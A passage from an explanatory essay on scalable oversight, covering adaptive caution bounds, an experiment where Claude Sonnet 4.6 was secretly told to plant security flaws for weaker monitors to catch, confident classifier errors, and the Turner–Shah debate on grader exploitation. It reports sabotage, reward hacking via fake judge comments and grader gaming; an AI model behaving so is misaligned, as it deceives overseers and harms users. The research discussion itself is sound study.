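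Success here means avoiding catastrophe at every step, so the chances multiply. An agent with a 0.01% risk at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps. If $\mu_t$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$, the goal is to make

$$R_T=\mathbb E\left[\log\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t^{\text{mentor}}-\log\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t^{\text{agent}}\right]$$

approach zero as $T$ grows. This is much stricter than Christiano's bound, which lets the total loss keep growing as long as the average falls. The paper proves that the agent can meet this goal while the share of steps on which it asks for help also approaches zero. A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), suggests uses such as a surgeon who stands ready to take over from an AI system.

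The result depends on the mentor's behaviour belonging to a class of rules simple enough to learn from examples. It also assumes that an action the mentor approved in one situation is probably safe in similar situations. This is reasonable for many physical tasks, but one misplaced character can change which files a command deletes. An agent that treated the mistyped command as similar to the correct one wouldn't ask for help. The agent also does only about as well as the mentor, so it repeats the mentor's mistakes.

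### Adjusting caution after mistakes

Developers also have to decide how cautious to make the system. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, William Overman and Mohsen Bayati adjust this automatically while the system works. For each decision, the main system proposes several actions and gives each one a value $U(a)$. One of them is a safe baseline $a_0$, such as doing nothing. Weaker overseers then score every action, and the penalty for an action is how far their scores differ from their scores for the baseline:

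$$\Delta(a)=\sum_i|q_i(a)-q_i(a_0)|$$

The system takes the action with the highest $U(a)-\lambda\Delta(a)$. Afterwards it learns whether the action caused harm, recorded as a loss $\ell$ between 0 and 1, and updates its caution:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\eta(\ell-\alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is the harm rate the developer is willing to accept. With $\alpha$ at 5% and $\eta$ at 0.3, one harmful action raises $\lambda$ by 0.285 and each safe action lowers it by 0.015. It therefore takes 19 safe actions to undo the effect of one harmful one.

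The guarantee follows from adding up these changes. Above some level $\bar\lambda$, the penalty outweighs any benefit and the system always chooses the baseline. The baseline does no harm, so $\lambda$ starts to fall and can never rise more than one step above $\bar\lambda$. If $\lambda$ starts at $\lambda_0$, the average loss up to step $t$, counting from zero, is therefore at most

$$\alpha+\frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta+1}{t+1}$$

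If $\lambda_0$ is 3 below $\bar\lambda$ and $\eta$ is 0.3, the second term is 3.7 percentage points after 300 decisions and 0.1 points after 10,000. The bound holds whatever situations arise, even if an adversary chooses them.

It does need a baseline that is always available and harmless, and the overseers must score every other action at least slightly differently from that baseline. If they barely distinguish a harmful action from the baseline, $\lambda$ has to become very large before the system avoids it. The system must also receive reports of the harm it causes. Random mistakes in these reports average out and delays do little damage, but a consistent bias can permanently raise the true harm rate. For example, if reviewers systematically overlook one kind of harm, $\lambda$ keeps falling while that harm continues.

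Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software issues. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each issue, with different amounts of effort. Half the time, the researchers secretly told it to plant a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed each patch, and each copy had access to only four random files from the project. The lowest-effort patch was the baseline and never contained a planted flaw.

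| Setting | Chosen patches with a planted flaw | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept close to its targets, but with a 5% target the system solved about half as many issues as it did without oversight, and only 2.3 percentage points more than the baseline. In a text-based game with moral choices, however, a 15% target reduced ethical violations from 21.5% of steps to 12.7% without lowering the system's reward.

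In another test, the researchers raised the share of sabotaged patches from 20% to 80% partway through. With a 5% target, 6.1% of the chosen patches contained a flaw during that period, compared with 18.2% under a majority vote with an adjustable threshold. This is good evidence that the method adapts to a change in behaviour. But the researchers had planted the flaws, so they could tell the system after every choice whether the patch was flawed. A company using the system might not discover a hidden flaw for months, if at all.

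Overman and Bayati say the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, because it controls a long-run rate. Setting the target to zero doesn't solve this, because with the same numbers as before, the bound still allows up to 11 fully harmful actions before the system settles on safe ones. To rule out even the first, developers would have to start with so much caution that the system always chose the baseline.

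### Confident errors

Seeking extra checks only when a classifier is uncertain will miss the errors it makes with high confidence. For example, Redwood's classifier scored the exploding-eyes passage as almost certainly harmless, and KataGo's network often rated its position as almost certainly won until just before it lost the ring of stones.

Training against a cautious classifier may even favour confident errors. If the classifier rejects everything it is unsure about, a bad action earns a reward only when the classifier is confidently wrong, and training then reinforces that action. Measuring unfamiliarity separately from the score makes it harder for bad actions to earn a reward this way, but the measure is another trained model that can have exploitable failures.

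People also have to review the commands that the classifier refers to them. If agents issue a million commands a day and the classifier refers 1% of them, reviewing each for two minutes would take about 333 hours a day, or roughly 42 people working eight-hour days. A referral helps only if the reviewer judges it correctly, and Anthropic's testers let most of the planted dangerous commands through.

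### Turner's objection to robust grading

The approaches based on low stakes, limited search and caution all assume that a system will exploit its classifier if it can. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that developers shouldn't build systems that seek high grades at all. He calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural".

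Suppose developers want an AI system to make diamonds, and a grader estimates how many diamonds each plan will produce. A system whose goal is high grades benefits from any plan the grader overrates. Turner is 95% confident that such plans exist, because the number of possible plans is enormous, the system is far more capable than the grader, and nobody can define real tasks exactly. But a system whose goal is to make diamonds has no reason to look for these plans, since fooling the grader doesn't produce diamonds.

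Turner makes a similar comparison between two children. One cares only about doing what his mother would judge to be hard work, so he benefits from tricking her. The other cares about working hard. He may still misjudge a plan, but he isn't looking for plans that he will misjudge. If he can reflect on his own thinking, he may even avoid situations that cloud his judgement, just as someone can avoid a place where they know they lose their temper.

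On this view, values don't have to be perfect. Turner describes a person's liking for sweets as thousands of small influences on their decisions. Removing one, such as salivating at the word "candy", wouldn't stop the person from liking sweets. A flaw in a grader is more dangerous because the system is searching for it. Turner doesn't object to all evaluation, though. Someone who thinks of five plans for an afternoon and picks the one that sounds most fun isn't a grade-seeker, because they want to have fun, not to find the highest-rated plan.

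Turner compares rewards to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the finished statue. A reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and the system may end up with goals that differ from the reward. A classifier with many failures could therefore still give the system good values if it rewarded the right behaviour in the situations that came up during training. Turner points out that people acquired their values without a robust grader.

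### Replies to Turner

The researcher Rohin Shah replied that any useful AI system must choose its plans very selectively, however it works internally. Every proposal therefore needs a reason why that selection will favour good outcomes instead of something slightly different. A grade-seeker might trick the grader, while a system with its own values might have slightly wrong ones. Shah illustrated the second danger with a child who values doing difficult things that require hard work, and who takes harder and harder courses while his marks get worse.

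In nearly every proposal that Shah thought might help, information about what is good comes from people. If they want a system to value diamonds but accidentally reward it for making pictures of diamonds, it may learn to value the pictures. If they reward it for making any pretty, transparent rock, it may later fill the universe with quartz. Shah would therefore still want debate, amplification and tools for inspecting a model's internal workings, which can all help instil the right values. He also thought an imperfect grader could be good enough if the system couldn't exploit its remaining errors.

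Turner agreed that debate and amplification would produce systems with goals of their own. He accepted that their values would have to be "pretty good", but would not have to withstand a deliberate search for flaws. He also thought that giving up on unexploitable graders should change what researchers work on, whereas Shah saw little practical difference.

Another commenter argued that Turner had only hidden the conflict. Suppose the system's concept of "diamond" differs slightly from the developer's. What the system rates as a brilliant new way to make diamonds may look to the developer like exploiting a loophole. No part of the system is trying to deceive anyone, but the result is the same as if one were.

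Another objection is that imperfect values may not stay harmless as a system becomes more capable. A thoughtful system might study its own habits, work out what they seem to aim at, and pursue that aim directly. Similarly, a kind person can turn ordinary decency into an extreme moral theory. Turner himself expected some small changes in the balance of a system's values to suddenly produce very different behaviour, and considered this a key source of danger. He wanted researchers to learn which changes have this effect.

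Turner's argument is strongest for a system that already has roughly the right values. It is weaker for the training that is supposed to produce them, because training searches for whatever earns a reward. The model that Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic learned to add fake judge's comments to its solutions because training rewarded them, and it didn't need to want high grades for this to happen. A developer who follows Turner's approach must therefore instil good values before training finds large errors in the classifier, or prevent training from rewarding those errors.

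Researchers could test parts of this disagreement by training systems with a classifier that has a known flaw, in situations where no system can reach the flaw. They could then explain the flaw to the trained systems and make it easy to exploit. If Turner is right about such training, systems that had learned to value the task would not exploit the flaw, and more capable systems would avoid it at least as often as less capable ones. If the systems exploited it whenever the grade counted, that would show they had learned to seek grades.

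Testing Shah's concern requires a different experiment. Researchers could train several systems on labels with slightly different errors, then let each consider more and more plans using its own judgement instead of an external grader. If the results kept improving by the researchers' standards, imperfect values would look fairly safe. If the results improved and then got worse, as they do when a system optimises against a flawed reward model, a system's own values would need much of the robustness that a grader needs. Researchers would have to use tasks whose answers they can check, so even a good result wouldn't show whether the values hold up on work that nobody can judge.
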